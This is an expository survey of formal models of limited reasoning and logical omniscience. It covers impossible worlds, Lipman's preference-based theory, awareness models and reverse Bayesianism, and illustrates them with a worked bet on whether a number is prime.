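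Jago builds a model in which this is a theorem. The model ranks impossible worlds by the size of the shortest proof that they are inconsistent. Openly contradictory worlds rank lowest, and consistent worlds have infinite rank. An agent takes seriously only the worlds above a vague threshold. A world above the threshold can leave out an easy consequence of what it contains, but it cannot contain the negation of that consequence, because the proof of its inconsistency would then be too short.

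It is also vague which of these worlds the agent leaves open, so the model gives each agent several alternative sets of open worlds. Something is determinate only if it holds on all the alternatives. For any easy consequence of what the agent determinately knows, at least one alternative contains no impossible worlds where the consequence does not hold, so the agent knows the consequence on that alternative. It is therefore never determinate that the agent does not know such a consequence.

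Bjerring and Skipper object that the comparison with vague words assumes what it should support, since someone who thought knowledge could stop at a definite line would see no resemblance. They also offer a counterexample, a simple artificial agent that believes only p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p₂. Since the agent is not omniscient, it must be missing an easy consequence, so it definitely doesn't believe p₂.

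Jago could reply that the agent does believe p₂, because his test for unspoken belief is whether an attentive agent would say yes if asked. But then p₃ becomes an easy consequence of what the agent believes, and the same question arises about p₃.

Their other main objection is that indeterminacy does not explain what competent agents can do. If someone asks the simple agent whether p₂ is true, it will say yes at once. Bjerring and Skipper say that the question prompts an inference, which gives the agent a belief it did not have before, and they build a model of belief change on this idea. If it is merely indeterminate whether the agent believes p₂, its immediate answer remains unexplained. A planner has the same difficulty. It must take the $60, take the box or pay for a test, and an observer's inability to say exactly which consequence it overlooked does not help it choose.

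### What the four approaches can describe

The other well-known ways of avoiding omniscience seem very different from impossible worlds. The syntactic approach lists the sentences an agent knows. On the awareness approach, an agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible and belongs to its awareness set, the list of sentences it can entertain. The algorithmic approach gives the agent a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" for a sentence, and the agent knows the sentences that get a "Yes".

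Halpern and Pucella review a theorem, due to Heinrich Wansing and to Fagin and colleagues, that in one sense all four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of sentences the agent is to know, however strange, and any consistent set of sentences to be true in the actual world, each approach has a model that fits both sets exactly. With impossible worlds, the agent leaves open a single impossible world, in which exactly the sentences it is to know are true. With awareness, the agent leaves open no worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds left open, and the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows.

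Halpern and Pucella show that the four approaches are so flexible that, without further conditions, none of them makes any general principle about knowledge valid. For example, if an agent knows "A and B", it does not follow that the agent knows A, or anything else.

The theorem also depends on letting the agent rule out every possible world, including the actual one. If the agent must leave at least one possible world open, everything it knows must be true there, so in the impossible-worlds and awareness models it cannot know two sentences that contradict each other. This restriction doesn't apply to the list and algorithm models, because they define knowledge without using worlds.

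If the agent must leave at least one possible world open, impossible worlds and awareness also differ from each other. Suppose the agent knows A in the possible world left open. With impossible worlds, it must also know A in the actual world, because its knowledge depends on the same set of worlds in every world. With awareness, it may not actually know A, since its awareness set can differ between worlds. Halpern and Pucella note that the condition becomes especially important once the worlds are assigned probabilities.

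### Doing without impossible worlds

Some philosophers think that ordinary possible worlds are enough. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, starts from Robert Stalnaker's point that we should be careful about what the evidence against omniscience is. We observe people saying that they don't know the twelfth digit of π, wrongly accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change, or making a stupid move at chess. We don't observe a credence below 1 in a mathematical truth. A theory has to explain this behaviour, but it need not suppose that the person leaves open an impossible world.

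Stalnaker's explanation is that the person does not know which proposition a sentence expresses. People could have used the word "prime" or the numeral "8,633" differently, so there are possible worlds in which the sentence "8,633 is prime" is true. Someone who has not done the division has not ruled out those worlds, and so lacks contingent information about language.

The logician Max Cresswell had made a similar suggestion in 1973 about words such as "and" and "not". Jago objects that first-year logic students can easily tell the ordinary meanings of these words from deviant ones. If that were enough to recognize tautologies, the students would know all of them, but they don't.

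Stalnaker therefore combines this view with another, that beliefs come in fragments. David Lewis, who also defended the idea, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In his explanation, different parts of his belief system guided him in different situations, and each part was consistent on its own. Similarly, a student may know every rule needed to evaluate a formula without ever combining them.

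Jago agrees that people sometimes fail to combine beliefs held in separate fragments, but denies that this accounts for every failure of omniscience. A person working on a difficult proof may have written all the premises on one page and be thinking about them together. On the fragments view, the only work would be joining the premises with "and", which is trivial, and every conclusion would then follow without further effort.

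Elga and Rayo's version can answer this. They represent an agent by an access table, in which each row pairs a type of situation with the credences that guide the agent there. Two people may both know how to spell "dreamt", although only one can think of it when solving a crossword clue for a six-letter word ending in MT. The other has the information in the row for writing essays but not in the row for solving this clue. The credences in each row obey the probability axioms over ordinary possible worlds, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff according to the row for its current situation.

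Elga and Rayo treat logical competence as information about how words like "and" and "not" work in the particular sentences the agent is attending to. Someone can have all the premises on one page and still lack this information about the sentences that lead to the conclusion.

Elga and Rayo's main example is close to the primality bet. Someone offers John Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence amounts to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy and that it is not both, but Watson cannot see this at first. At any credence above 1 in 20, he should prefer taking the bet to refusing it. He can also think it over, which Elga and Rayo treat as another act with an expected payoff. As he attends to each part of the sentence in turn, he learns how the connecting words work there and conditions on what he has learned. He eventually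 gives the sentence a credence of 0 and declines the bet. Because each thing he learns is contingent, ordinary conditioning can change his credences.

Elga and Rayo acknowledge that their simple model can still be too demanding. Suppose someone is attending to the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart", and correctly assigns credence 4/52 to the first, 13/52 to the second, and 1/52 to their conjunction. The model requires this person to assign 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart" immediately, though a sensible person might need a moment to work it out.

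A more basic objection is that mathematicians make mistakes about mathematics, not just about words. Gottlob Frege's logical system turned out to be inconsistent, and his mistake was about the nature of sets. Elga and Rayo answer that a belief is a pattern of behaviour across the whole table, so Frege could have a false belief about sets even though no row assigned any credence to an impossible state of affairs.

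This is easier to accept for Watson's bet, which pays according to whether a sentence is true, than for payoffs that do not depend on anyone's words. Suppose a machine tests n and releases the $100 if n is prime. An agent that knows exactly how the machine works is still uncertain what it will do, and it is hard to see how that could be uncertainty about the meaning of "prime". A defender could say that the agent's knowledge of the machine is in fragments, but then fragmentation alone explains the uncertainty.

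### The model against the five requirements

A model with impossible worlds but no probabilities allows the agent to remain uncertain whether n is prime after reading all 500 digits, which the standard model forbids. But it does not represent the agent's degree of uncertainty, so it cannot distinguish a credence of 1/2, at which the full test is worth its $16 cost, from a credence of 0.9, at which it is not.

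The agent can also leave open different results of a computation it has not run. In one world the full test prints "prime" and the box pays $100, and in another the test prints "composite" and the box pays nothing. However, the modeller has to write the connection between the test's output and the payout into each list by hand. The model equally allows an impossible world in which the test prints "composite" and the box pays anyway.

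The model works best for describing changes of belief. When the test prints "composite", the agent discards the worlds in which the test prints "prime", so learning a logical fact works like learning that there is no dog in the yard. This rule does not account for the computation the test requires.

The model fails to handle obvious consequences, for the reason given in the collapse argument. A modeller can ensure that an agent which finds a factor of n also believes that n is composite, by adding "n is composite" to the right lists. But a general rule that every world must contain its easy consequences would bring back omniscience.

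Whether this model takes less work than the computation it judges depends on how the agent chooses which impossible worlds to include. Looking up a sentence on a list takes little work once somebody has written the list, but choosing the worlds takes much more. An agent that used Jago's ranking to choose them would have to find the shortest proof that each world is inconsistent. For the world that is wrong about whether n is prime, this means looking for a proof that settles whether n is prime, which is the work the agent was deciding whether to do.

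## Probabilities and preferences over impossible worlds

An agent needs credences to judge whether a test is worth running, and impossible worlds alone do not provide them. The simplest way to supply them is to weight impossible worlds just as possible worlds are weighted. The agent's credence in a sentence is then the total weight of all the worlds that list it.

### The primality bet with three worlds

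When the agent planned its tests, it considered three cases. It can now treat each case as a world:

| World | Weight at the start | After the quick check clears n | After the full test also finds n prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is prime and the quick check clears it | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| n is composite and the quick check clears it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| n is composite and the quick check exposes it | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

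The box pays $100 in the first world and nothing in the others. Exactly one of the three worlds is possible, and running the tests rules out the other two.

When n passes the quick check, the agent drops the world where n fails it and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. This is ordinary conditioning, but it now works for a logical fact because the agent's credence in the result was 3/4 beforehand instead of 1. With these figures the agent can work out the $66 plan as before.

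The model therefore meets the first requirement, intermediate credences, and the second, credences for test results linked to payoffs. It also supplies the rule for changing beliefs needed to meet the third, though the costs of $2 and $16 come from outside the model. The agent recognises obvious consequences only because the modeller wrote the worlds carefully. Using three worlds takes little computation, which meets the fifth requirement, but somebody has to choose the worlds and their weights first.

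### Credences with almost no rules

If a modeller can include impossible worlds without restriction, credences obey almost no laws. Halpern and Pucella point out that the weights of the worlds still add up to 1, but the credences in a sentence and its negation may not. Suppose an agent gives weight to only two worlds, one that lists both "n is prime" and "n is not prime" and one that lists neither. If the contradictory world has weight 0.7, the agent's credence in each sentence is 0.7, and the two credences add up to 1.4. If it has weight 0.3, they add up to 0.6.

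Halpern and Pucella give a complete set of axioms for models of this kind. The axioms replace the usual laws of probability with a single rule, that every credence lies between 0 and 1. To prove completeness, they show how to build a model for any finite set of credences within those bounds. They order the sentences by credence and use a series of worlds whose lists are nested.

Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, works through the same construction for three sentences. Suppose we want an agent with a credence of 0.9 in "7 divides n", 0.7 in "n is prime" and 0.2 in "n is composite". Four worlds are enough:

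- one that lists all three sentences, with a weight of 0.2
- one that lists "7 divides n" and "n is prime", with a weight of 0.5
- one that lists only "7 divides n", with a weight of 0.2
- one that lists nothing, with a weight of 0.1

The weights add up to 1, and each sentence gets the credence we wanted. "n is prime", for example, is true in the worlds with weights of 0.2 and 0.5. The agent is nearly certain that 7 divides n and fairly confident that n is prime, and the model allows this. (Awareness models do not, because all their worlds are possible and equivalent sentences therefore keep equal credences.)

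A planner cannot use credences as loose as these, because the formula for the value of a computation averages over the possible results, and the credences in those results have to add up to 1. Suppose an agent had a credence of 0.7 that the full test would print "prime" and 0.7 that it would print "composite". The formula would give choosing after the test a value of 0.7 × $100 + 0.7 × $60 = $112, which is more than the box can pay.

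Restricting which sentences a world can list solves this. Elliott notes that if every world must list each sentence or its negation, the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to at least 1. If worlds also cannot list both, the total is exactly 1. The three worlds of the primality bet satisfy both conditions for the few sentences they contain.

Elliott's main objection is that, without such restrictions, most of an agent's credences are in sets of worlds that no sentence describes. Probability theory normally requires an agent with a credence in a set of worlds to also have one in the set of all other worlds. For example, an agent with a credence in the set of worlds that list "n is prime" must also have one in the set of worlds that leave it out. No sentence is true in exactly the worlds that leave it out. "n is not prime" is not, because some worlds list both sentences and some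 list neither. The agent therefore has at least as many credences in sets that no sentence describes as in sets that some sentence does.

A modeller can avoid this by making the worlds respect "not" and "and". But Elliott argues that this makes the agent close to logically infallible again if the worlds are reasonably varied. In the primality bet, the model assumes little logical ability. An agent can be perfect at combining a handful of sentences with "not" and "and" without knowing whether n is prime, because the model treats "n is prime" as a single unit. The ability assumed grows steeply with the number of sentences, as in Cherniak's example of checking 140 beliefs.

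### A box and a digit of √2

In these models the modeller chooses the worlds. The economist Barton Lipman proposed deriving them from the agent's choices instead. His *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) describes an agent choosing between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box contains f(1) dollars, where f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. The box is therefore empty if that digit is 1 and contains $200 if it isn't.

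If the digit is not a 1, the box contains $200 in every possible world, so it is equivalent to $200 in cash under the standard theory. But someone who thought all ten digits were equally likely would value the box at $180.

One could try to fix this by adding inconsistent states to Savage's theory and leaving the rest alone. Lipman has three objections. One is that the agent would have far too many acts to compare, which is an odd way to model limited reasoning. In Savage's theory, an act is a function from states to payoffs, and the agent must have preferences over all acts. With a single possible state, an act is just an amount of money. But suppose the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks each could be anything from 0 to 9. Lipman then counts at least 100,000 states, so an act becomes a list of at least 100,000 amounts. (Counting every combination of digits as a state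 would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.)

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online post, objects to Savage's theory on similar grounds, because the theory makes agents rank acts they consider impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. The post favours a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent ranks only propositions it considers possible. This removes the impossible acts, but the propositions still obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", and the framework has no rule for which mathematical falsehoods to include.

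Lipman also objects that some of the added states would be bizarre. Suppose the blackboard said f(x) = 200x and the agent failed to see that f(1) = 200. The model would need a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200. Even if it rains today, one can consistently describe a state in which today is dry, but not one in which multiplication works as usual and 200 times 1 is something other than 200.

The remaining objection, which Lipman thinks may be the most important, is about conditional preferences. Savage's theory requires the agent to have sensible preferences given any event. Suppose there are three envelopes, a, b and c, and the agent learns that a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a. The agent now has no sensible way to prefer one envelope over the others.

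### Deriving the worlds from choices

To avoid all three problems, Lipman starts with only the possible worlds and the ordinary acts. The data are the agent's preferences between those acts after it receives each consistent set of information and does whatever thinking it does. Lipman introduces the impossible worlds only at the end, as part of a description of those preferences.

While the sheet in the primality bet is face down, the possible worlds differ over which number is on it. The box is an act that pays $100 in the worlds where that number is prime. Suppose the number is n, which is prime. Then "the number is n" and "the number is n, and n is prime" are true in the same possible worlds. An agent that takes the $60 after learning only the shorter statement, but takes the box after learning the longer one, has not recognized that they are equivalent. Lipman's method therefore adds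 an impossible world that lists "the number is n" but not "n is prime".

In general, one set of information, I, tells the agent at least as much as another, J, if J follows logically from I and adding J to I would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. (The same holds if the agent treats I and J as equivalent.) The new set of worlds has to reflect this ordering, so that every world that lists all of I also lists all of J. Lipman proves that such a set of worlds exists if and only if the agent's preferences are "consistent", which means that they meet two conditions:

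- If I tells the agent at least as much as J, and J tells it at least as much as K, then I tells it at least as much as K.
- I tells the agent at least as much as J if and only if I tells it at least as much as each item in J taken alone.

The main theorem adds expected utility. The aim is to find a set of worlds of this kind, a probability for each world, a utility function for money, and a payoff for every act in every impossible world, while leaving payoffs in the possible worlds unchanged. These must reproduce the agent's preferences, so that given any information, the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated over the worlds that list that information. The possible worlds among them must also have positive probability, since otherwise the result would be almost trivial.

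Lipman shows that this can be done only if the agent's preferences are consistent and a utility function can represent them after each set of information. Information that leaves the agent indifferent between all acts does not count. These conditions are also sufficient if either the language contains at least one contradiction, as almost any language does, or the preferences satisfy a weak version of one of Savage's axioms. Under this version, when the agent recognizes that its information settles which possible world it is in, its preferences must depend only on the payoffs in that world. The theorem also assumes finitely many possible worlds and finitely many different preference orderings for the agent.

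### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers nearly any pattern of preferences that a utility function can represent after each set of information. It does not require Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that an agent that would prefer one act to another whether or not some event happens should prefer it now. The theorem is this general because an act's payoff in an impossible world is unrestricted. In the proof, Lipman gives equal probability to all the worlds that matter, then sets the payoffs in the impossible ones so that the totals match the agent's preferences.

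This freedom makes the theory a poor guide to the agent's credences. Suppose n is prime, and an agent that has read its digits values the box at $90. The natural interpretation is that the agent gives probability 0.9 to the possible world, where the box pays $100, and 0.1 to an impossible world where it pays nothing. But equal probabilities fit just as well if the box pays $80 in the impossible world, even though no box pays $80 in reality. Lipman acknowledges that the set of worlds is not unique and leaves restrictions on the payoffs to later work.

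The difference matters for a planner because it changes the value of the full test. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the test is worth $6, because the agent would switch to the $60 if n turned out to be composite. With equal probabilities and an $80 payoff, the test is worth nothing, because the agent would take the box whatever the result. One could tell the two descriptions apart by asking what the agent would choose if it learned that n was composite. But n is prime, so this information is inconsistent, and Lipman's theory excludes preferences given inconsistent information. This exclusion removes the problem of the three envelopes, but a planner has to consider both results of a test before it knows which one is impossible.

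The consistency conditions also rule out some agents that a theory of computing should cover. Lipman points out that the first condition excludes agents with a fixed amount of time for reasoning. Suppose an agent learns the digit sum of n and works out that n is a multiple of 3, but then runs out of time. If it had started from "n is a multiple of 3", it could have worked out that the box is worthless. The condition wrongly implies that it can also work this out from the digit sum. The other condition excludes an agent that learns nothing from either of two facts alone but sees what follows when it has both.

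Lipman answers the charge that impossible worlds are arbitrary by calling them "no more ad hoc than utility functions or subjective probabilities". Economists use utilities because they are a convenient way to describe preferences that meet certain conditions, and the impossible worlds have the same justification. Lipman (1993), in *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, had already argued that none of the many nonstandard logics on offer was obviously the right one, so it was better to derive an agent's logic from its preferences. On this view it also makes no sense to ask how a limited agent could calculate expected utilities over impossible worlds. The calculation only describes what the agent manages to do. (Lipman had tried a different answer to that question in 1991.)

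Deriving credences from preferences works well for an economist describing someone else's choices. It is much less useful to an agent deciding whether to run a test, because the agent would need to know its preferences first. The usual theory of utility has the same limitation as a description, but an agent can at least use it to detect inconsistencies in its preferences. Lipman's conditions are too weak to reveal many such inconsistencies. *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) gives another theorem for agents whose credences violate the probability axioms, but it also starts from preferences the agent already has.

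Lipman leaves the cost of computing to future work, but suggests how one might infer it. An agent should compute more when its options make the answer more valuable, so an observer could vary the options and see how the agent's reasoning changes. Suppose the full test is the only one available and the agent has even odds on n. The test is worth $20 if the certain payment is $60, and $15 if it is $70. If the agent runs the test in the first case but not in the second, the observer can infer that running it costs the agent between $15 and $20, though the agent needed to know this cost before it chose.

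### Realizing that one thing implies another

In the primality bet, the agent learned by removing worlds. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020, revised January 2026), Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that not all reasoning works this way. They start from bets on sentences instead of acts over possible worlds, so two descriptions of the same payoff can count as different options. Each bet pays a fixed amount if any sentence in a given set is true. The agent perceives that A implies B if adding A to a set of winning sentences that already includes B never makes the bet more attractive to the agent. If the agent's preferences are transitive, some set of worlds exactly matches the implications it perceives. There is also a largest such set and, if the agent distinguishes only finitely many bets in this way, a smallest.

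Suppose an agent leaves open three worlds, each with one sentence on its list. The sentences are "7 divides n", "n is composite" and "n is prime", and the worlds have weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The agent prefers a bet that wins on either of the first two sentences to a bet on "n is composite" alone. It then realizes that if 7 divides n, n must be composite. It adds "n is composite" to the first world's list, which raises its credence that n is composite from 0.4 to 0.5.

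The agent has removed no worlds, and removing one could not have had this effect, because none of the three listed both sentences. Discarding the world with "7 divides n" would have made the agent certain that 7 does not divide n. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call the agent's change implication-based updating. The agent keeps every implication it already perceived and adds new ones, but sentences it thought incompatible can turn out to be true together. A planner therefore can't value such a realization in advance unless it already leaves open a world in which both sentences are true.

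Observers can also struggle to detect when an agent has missed an implication. In an earlier version of the paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) used bets on single sentences, and found that these reveal for certain that an agent has missed that A implies B only if it prefers betting on A to betting on B. The agent above would pass this test, because it prefers betting on "n is composite" to betting on "7 divides n" even before it sees the connection. The later version uses bets on sets of sentences, which do expose the missed implication. The earlier version also includes a proof that worlds with ordinary probabilities can reproduce any credences in single sentences if nothing restricts which sentences are true in which worlds. But the construction, which they call "extraordinarily wasteful", uses a separate set of worlds for every sentence.

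An act has no clear payoff in a world that lists contradictory sentences. Suppose an agent gives 0.5 to a world where n is only prime, 0.3 to one where it is only composite, and 0.2 to one that lists both. The box's expected payoff could then be anywhere from $50 to $70, depending on what it pays in the contradictory world. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose a cautious rule, under which the agent prefers one act to another only if the first act's lowest expected payoff is higher than the second's highest. The $60 falls inside the box's range, so the agent prefers neither.

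### Choosing which worlds to include

Halpern and Pucella observe that neither the urn models nor Lipman's theory explains how to generate the impossible worlds, even for a question as simple as whether a number is prime. Lipman does show how to generate them for an agent that recognizes every implication from one sentence to another. All of that agent's impossible worlds can be built from the possible ones by listing the sentences that several possible worlds share and then merging such lists. But if n is prime, "the number is n" implies "the number is prime", however long the proof is, so such an agent would know whether n was prime as soon as it read the digits.

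Halpern and Pucella sketch an approach that suits the primality bet better. The modeller starts from a rough description of the situation, includes every world that fits it, and applies a simple test to remove worlds that are clearly impossible. The test might establish that 3 is prime, but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1, which has more than seven million digits, is prime. If the agent cares about k numbers, there are 2ᵏ worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite. The description leaves out how multiplication works in each world, so the agent does not find a pair of factors just by looking. As the agent computes more, the test becomes stronger and removes more worlds.

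For the primality bet, one can start with the four combinations of truth values for "n is prime" and "the quick check clears n". The agent knows that the check clears every prime, so a simple test can rule out the world where n is prime but the check doesn't clear it. This leaves the three worlds in the table. A more thorough test lets the agent catch more obvious consequences, but it takes more work.

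The modeller must still decide which sentences to include, and the number of worlds grows quickly, with twenty numbers already giving more than a million. The approach also does not supply the weights. In the primality bet, they came from what the agent knew about the list, but most mathematical questions do not come from a list with a known share of right answers. Without that information, the agent might give all three worlds equal weight, which would make its credence that n is prime 1/3. The full test on its own would then be worth only $13.33, and the agent would refuse to pay $16 for it.

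## Awareness as a limit on belief

Anyone who models belief with impossible worlds has to choose which ones to include. In *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoid this choice by using only possible worlds and giving the agent an awareness set of sentences. The agent implicitly believes every sentence that is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and explicitly believes only those that are also in its awareness set. The idea is that, roughly speaking, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

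Suppose every world the agent considers possible obeys the rules of arithmetic. Then 8,633 is composite in all of them, so the agent implicitly believes this. If the awareness set contains the rules but not "8,633 is composite", the agent explicitly believes the rules without explicitly believing this consequence of them.

An agent's awareness set can be any set of sentences. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, points out that it could include "A and B" but not "B and A". This might suit a model of someone who reads down a list of search results and stops at the first good one. But awareness has no degrees, because a sentence is either in the set or not.

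### Having the concept and working out the answer

Being aware of a sentence can mean having the concepts needed to entertain it, or being able to work out whether it is true. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, call these "awareness of" and "awareness that".

Economists nearly always use "awareness" to mean having the concepts. In their models, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic sentence inside it, so an agent that can think about a claim can also think about its negation. Halpern and Pucella note that these models take no more work to build than a standard model of knowledge, since the modeller only has to say which basic sentences the agent is unaware of.

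This kind of awareness does not help with the primality bet. The agent knows what a prime is and can read all 500 digits of n, so "n is prime" and "n is composite" are both in its awareness set. One of them is true in every world it considers possible, so the agent explicitly believes that one without doing any work. Schipper doubts the assumption is harmless even in simpler cases, because someone may be able to think about each part of a complicated sentence but not put the parts together.

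If awareness means being able to work out the answer, the model does leave the agent ignorant. Halpern and Pucella describe how a modeller who knows that n is prime could represent an agent that doesn't. The modeller needs only one world, in which n is prime, and leaves "n is prime" out of the awareness set. The set can still include "I do not know that n is prime", so that the agent knows about its own ignorance. (An economist could not use this set, because it contains a sentence but not one of the sentences inside it.) Halpern and Pucella stress that the agent does not consider it possible that n is composite, since n is prime in its only world. The modeller has recorded that the agent cannot compute the answer, but has given it no alternatives to weigh.

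It is also unclear what implicit belief means. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it. Implicit beliefs could be defined as those the agent would hold if it became aware of the relevant sentences, but Schipper replies that becoming aware might also change the agent's other beliefs. He concedes that the objection may be weaker when awareness means something other than having the concepts. In the primality bet, at least, the digits of n determine a definite answer, which the agent could compute.

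### A student who has not heard of the theorem

Under Fagin and Halpern's 1988 definition, an agent can explicitly know something it has no way of working out. Kubono and Tojo give the example of two students who face the exam question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The proof uses three facts about triangles, and one student is unaware of the fact about exterior angles, so that student gets stuck partway through. But the answer follows from things both students implicitly know, and both are aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees" because it is in the question. Under the definition, both therefore explicitly know the answer.

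Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that unawareness can also keep an agent from telling worlds apart. Two worlds are alike for an agent if its awareness set is the same in both and they agree on every basic sentence in that set. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if the sentence is true in every world the agent can reach by a series of moves, each going to a world that is alike for it or that its information leaves open. The second student does not know the answer, because this student can move from the actual world to one where the missing step is false, and from there to one where x is not 30 degrees. The new logic can express everything the old one can, and more.

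The change helps with agents that lack a concept, but not with those that have every concept and have not done the computation. Kubono and Tojo acknowledge this limit and set aside the case of a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. The agent in the primality bet has the same problem.

### Credences ignore the awareness set

A planner needs credences, and the obvious way to add them is to assign probabilities to the worlds the agent considers possible, as in the standard model. This calculation does not use the awareness set. Halpern and Pucella prove that every axiom of probability remains valid in these models, including the rule that logically equivalent sentences get equal credence.

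The awareness set affects only what the agent knows about its own credences. If A and B are equivalent, the agent may not know that its credences in them are equal, because the sentence expressing that equality may be missing from the set. But the credences are still equal, so the agent can never know that they differ.

Suppose the worlds obey arithmetic. If n is prime, then after the agent has read the digits, the box pays $100 in every world it considers possible. Its credence that n is prime is 1, whatever its awareness set contains, and it takes the box. If n is composite, its credence is 0 and it takes the $60. The full test therefore has zero value, as in the standard model. But here, if n is prime and "n is prime" is missing from the awareness set, the agent values the box at $100 without explicitly believing that n is prime.

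A model could also restrict credences, so that an agent has none in a sentence outside its awareness set. Schipper describes models in which the probability of an event is undefined if the agent lacks the vocabulary to express it. This is reasonable for someone who has never heard of primes, but the agent in the bet has heard of them and needs a credence of about 1/2. An undefined credence is no more useful than a credence of 1 for working out the value of the test.

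The modeller can also treat "n is prime" as a basic sentence with no connection to n's digits. This allows a credence of 1/2, but the awareness set plays no part in allowing it, and the difficulty with basic sentences returns as soon as the modeller adds anything else about n.

Halpern and Pucella point out that assigning equal probabilities to equivalent sentences is no problem if the probabilities are objective, because the objective probability that n is prime must equal that of any equivalent claim. A planner, however, has to choose using its own degrees of belief.

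### Uncertainty about someone else's computation

Awareness models can represent uncertainty about what another agent has managed to compute. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice does not know or care what method Eve uses. She can divide her credence between worlds in which Eve is aware of the message and worlds in which Eve is not. If the worlds in which Eve is aware of it have a total weight of 0.3, Alice's credence that Eve has read the message is 0.3. Her credences obey the probability axioms, which is harmless here because whether Eve has succeeded is an empirical question.

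The method fails when Alice is ignorant of the same logical fact as Eve. Suppose a rival faces its own copy of the primality bet, and our agent has a credence of 0.3 that the rival has run the full test. A rival that has not run the test will take the $60, so the rival will take the box only if it has run the test and n is prime. Our agent's credence that n is prime is 1/2, so its credence that the rival will take the box should be 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. In an awareness model that obeys arithmetic, n is prime in all the worlds or in none of them. The model can therefore represent our agent's uncertainty about whether the rival has an answer but not about what the answer is, and the credence comes out as 0.3 or 0.

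An agent can also know that it is unaware of something. In an example that Schipper borrows from Halpern and Rêgo, a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist. The doctor cannot name a disease she has never heard of, but she can believe that such diseases exist and that the specialist knows about them. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo add sentences of the form "there is some sentence that I am unaware of". Their first version, in 2009, could not describe an agent that was unsure whether it was aware of everything, so in 2013 they let the available language differ from world to world.

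This is useful to a planner, which might suspect that someone has a faster test for primes and spend a few minutes asking other people about it. It does not change the planner's credence that n is prime.

### Why a standard state space cannot represent unawareness

Awareness models work best for the ignorance they are named after, that of an agent that has never thought of some option or outcome. Standard models cannot represent it at all, as the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998. They considered models with a single set of states, in which knowledge and unawareness apply to events, meaning sets of those states. They made four assumptions:

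- If an agent is unaware of something, it does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of some particular thing.
- If an agent is unaware of something, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- An agent knows whatever is true in every state.

Schipper gives a proof that takes one line in symbols. Suppose Zoe is unaware of foxes. Then she is also unaware of being unaware of foxes, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of foxes. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular thing, so "Zoe does not know that she is unaware of foxes" is true in every state. Zoe knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows this, which is a contradiction. She must therefore be aware of foxes and, by the same argument, of everything else.

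Fagin and Halpern's model avoids this problem because awareness applies to sentences instead of sets of states. An agent can be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in exactly the same states.

In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper found another solution, which economists can use without writing sentences in a formal language. They replaced the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary. States in a set with a smaller vocabulary are less detailed versions of states in a set with a larger one. An event can then hold in some states, fail in others, and be impossible to express in the rest.

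In their example, an owner is selling a firm whose shares are worth $100. There is an even chance that a lawsuit will reduce this by $20, and an even chance that a new use for the firm's product will raise it by $20. The owner is aware only of the lawsuit and values a share at $90, while a buyer is aware only of the new use and values it at $110. Both are glad to trade at $100, and each thinks the other is indifferent. In a standard model, two people who start from the same probabilities cannot both expect to gain from a purely speculative trade when their willingness to trade is common knowledge. The new result is fragile, because if the buyer has to pay a tax of $1 a share and still wants to buy at $100, the owner can tell that the buyer must see some advantage in the deal.

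Economists keep these agents perfectly rational about everything they can conceive of, so that they can study unawareness separately from mistakes in reasoning. Within each vocabulary, credences obey the ordinary probability axioms. Halpern and Rêgo proved in 2008 that the layered models can express exactly the same facts about knowledge and awareness as those of Fagin and Halpern's models in which awareness means having the concepts. The layered models therefore have the same trouble with the primality bet, because the agent knows the answer once its vocabulary includes "n is prime" and the rules of arithmetic.

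### Extending credences to new possibilities

Conditioning on new information lets an agent rule out possibilities, but it doesn't specify how to add possibilities when the agent becomes aware of something new. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that the agent should make room for the new possibilities by reducing all its old credences by the same proportion, which keeps the ratios between them the same.

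Suppose Zoe lets her hen out each morning, and has a credence of 0.6 that it will lay an egg that day and 0.4 that it won't. She then hears about foxes for the first time, and realizes that she might lose the hen. If she gives this a credence of 0.1, the other credences become 0.54 and 0.36. If she gives it 0.2, they become 0.48 and 0.32. In both cases the ratio between the original two credences is still 1.5. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because conditioning on the hen not being lost would restore Zoe's old credences.

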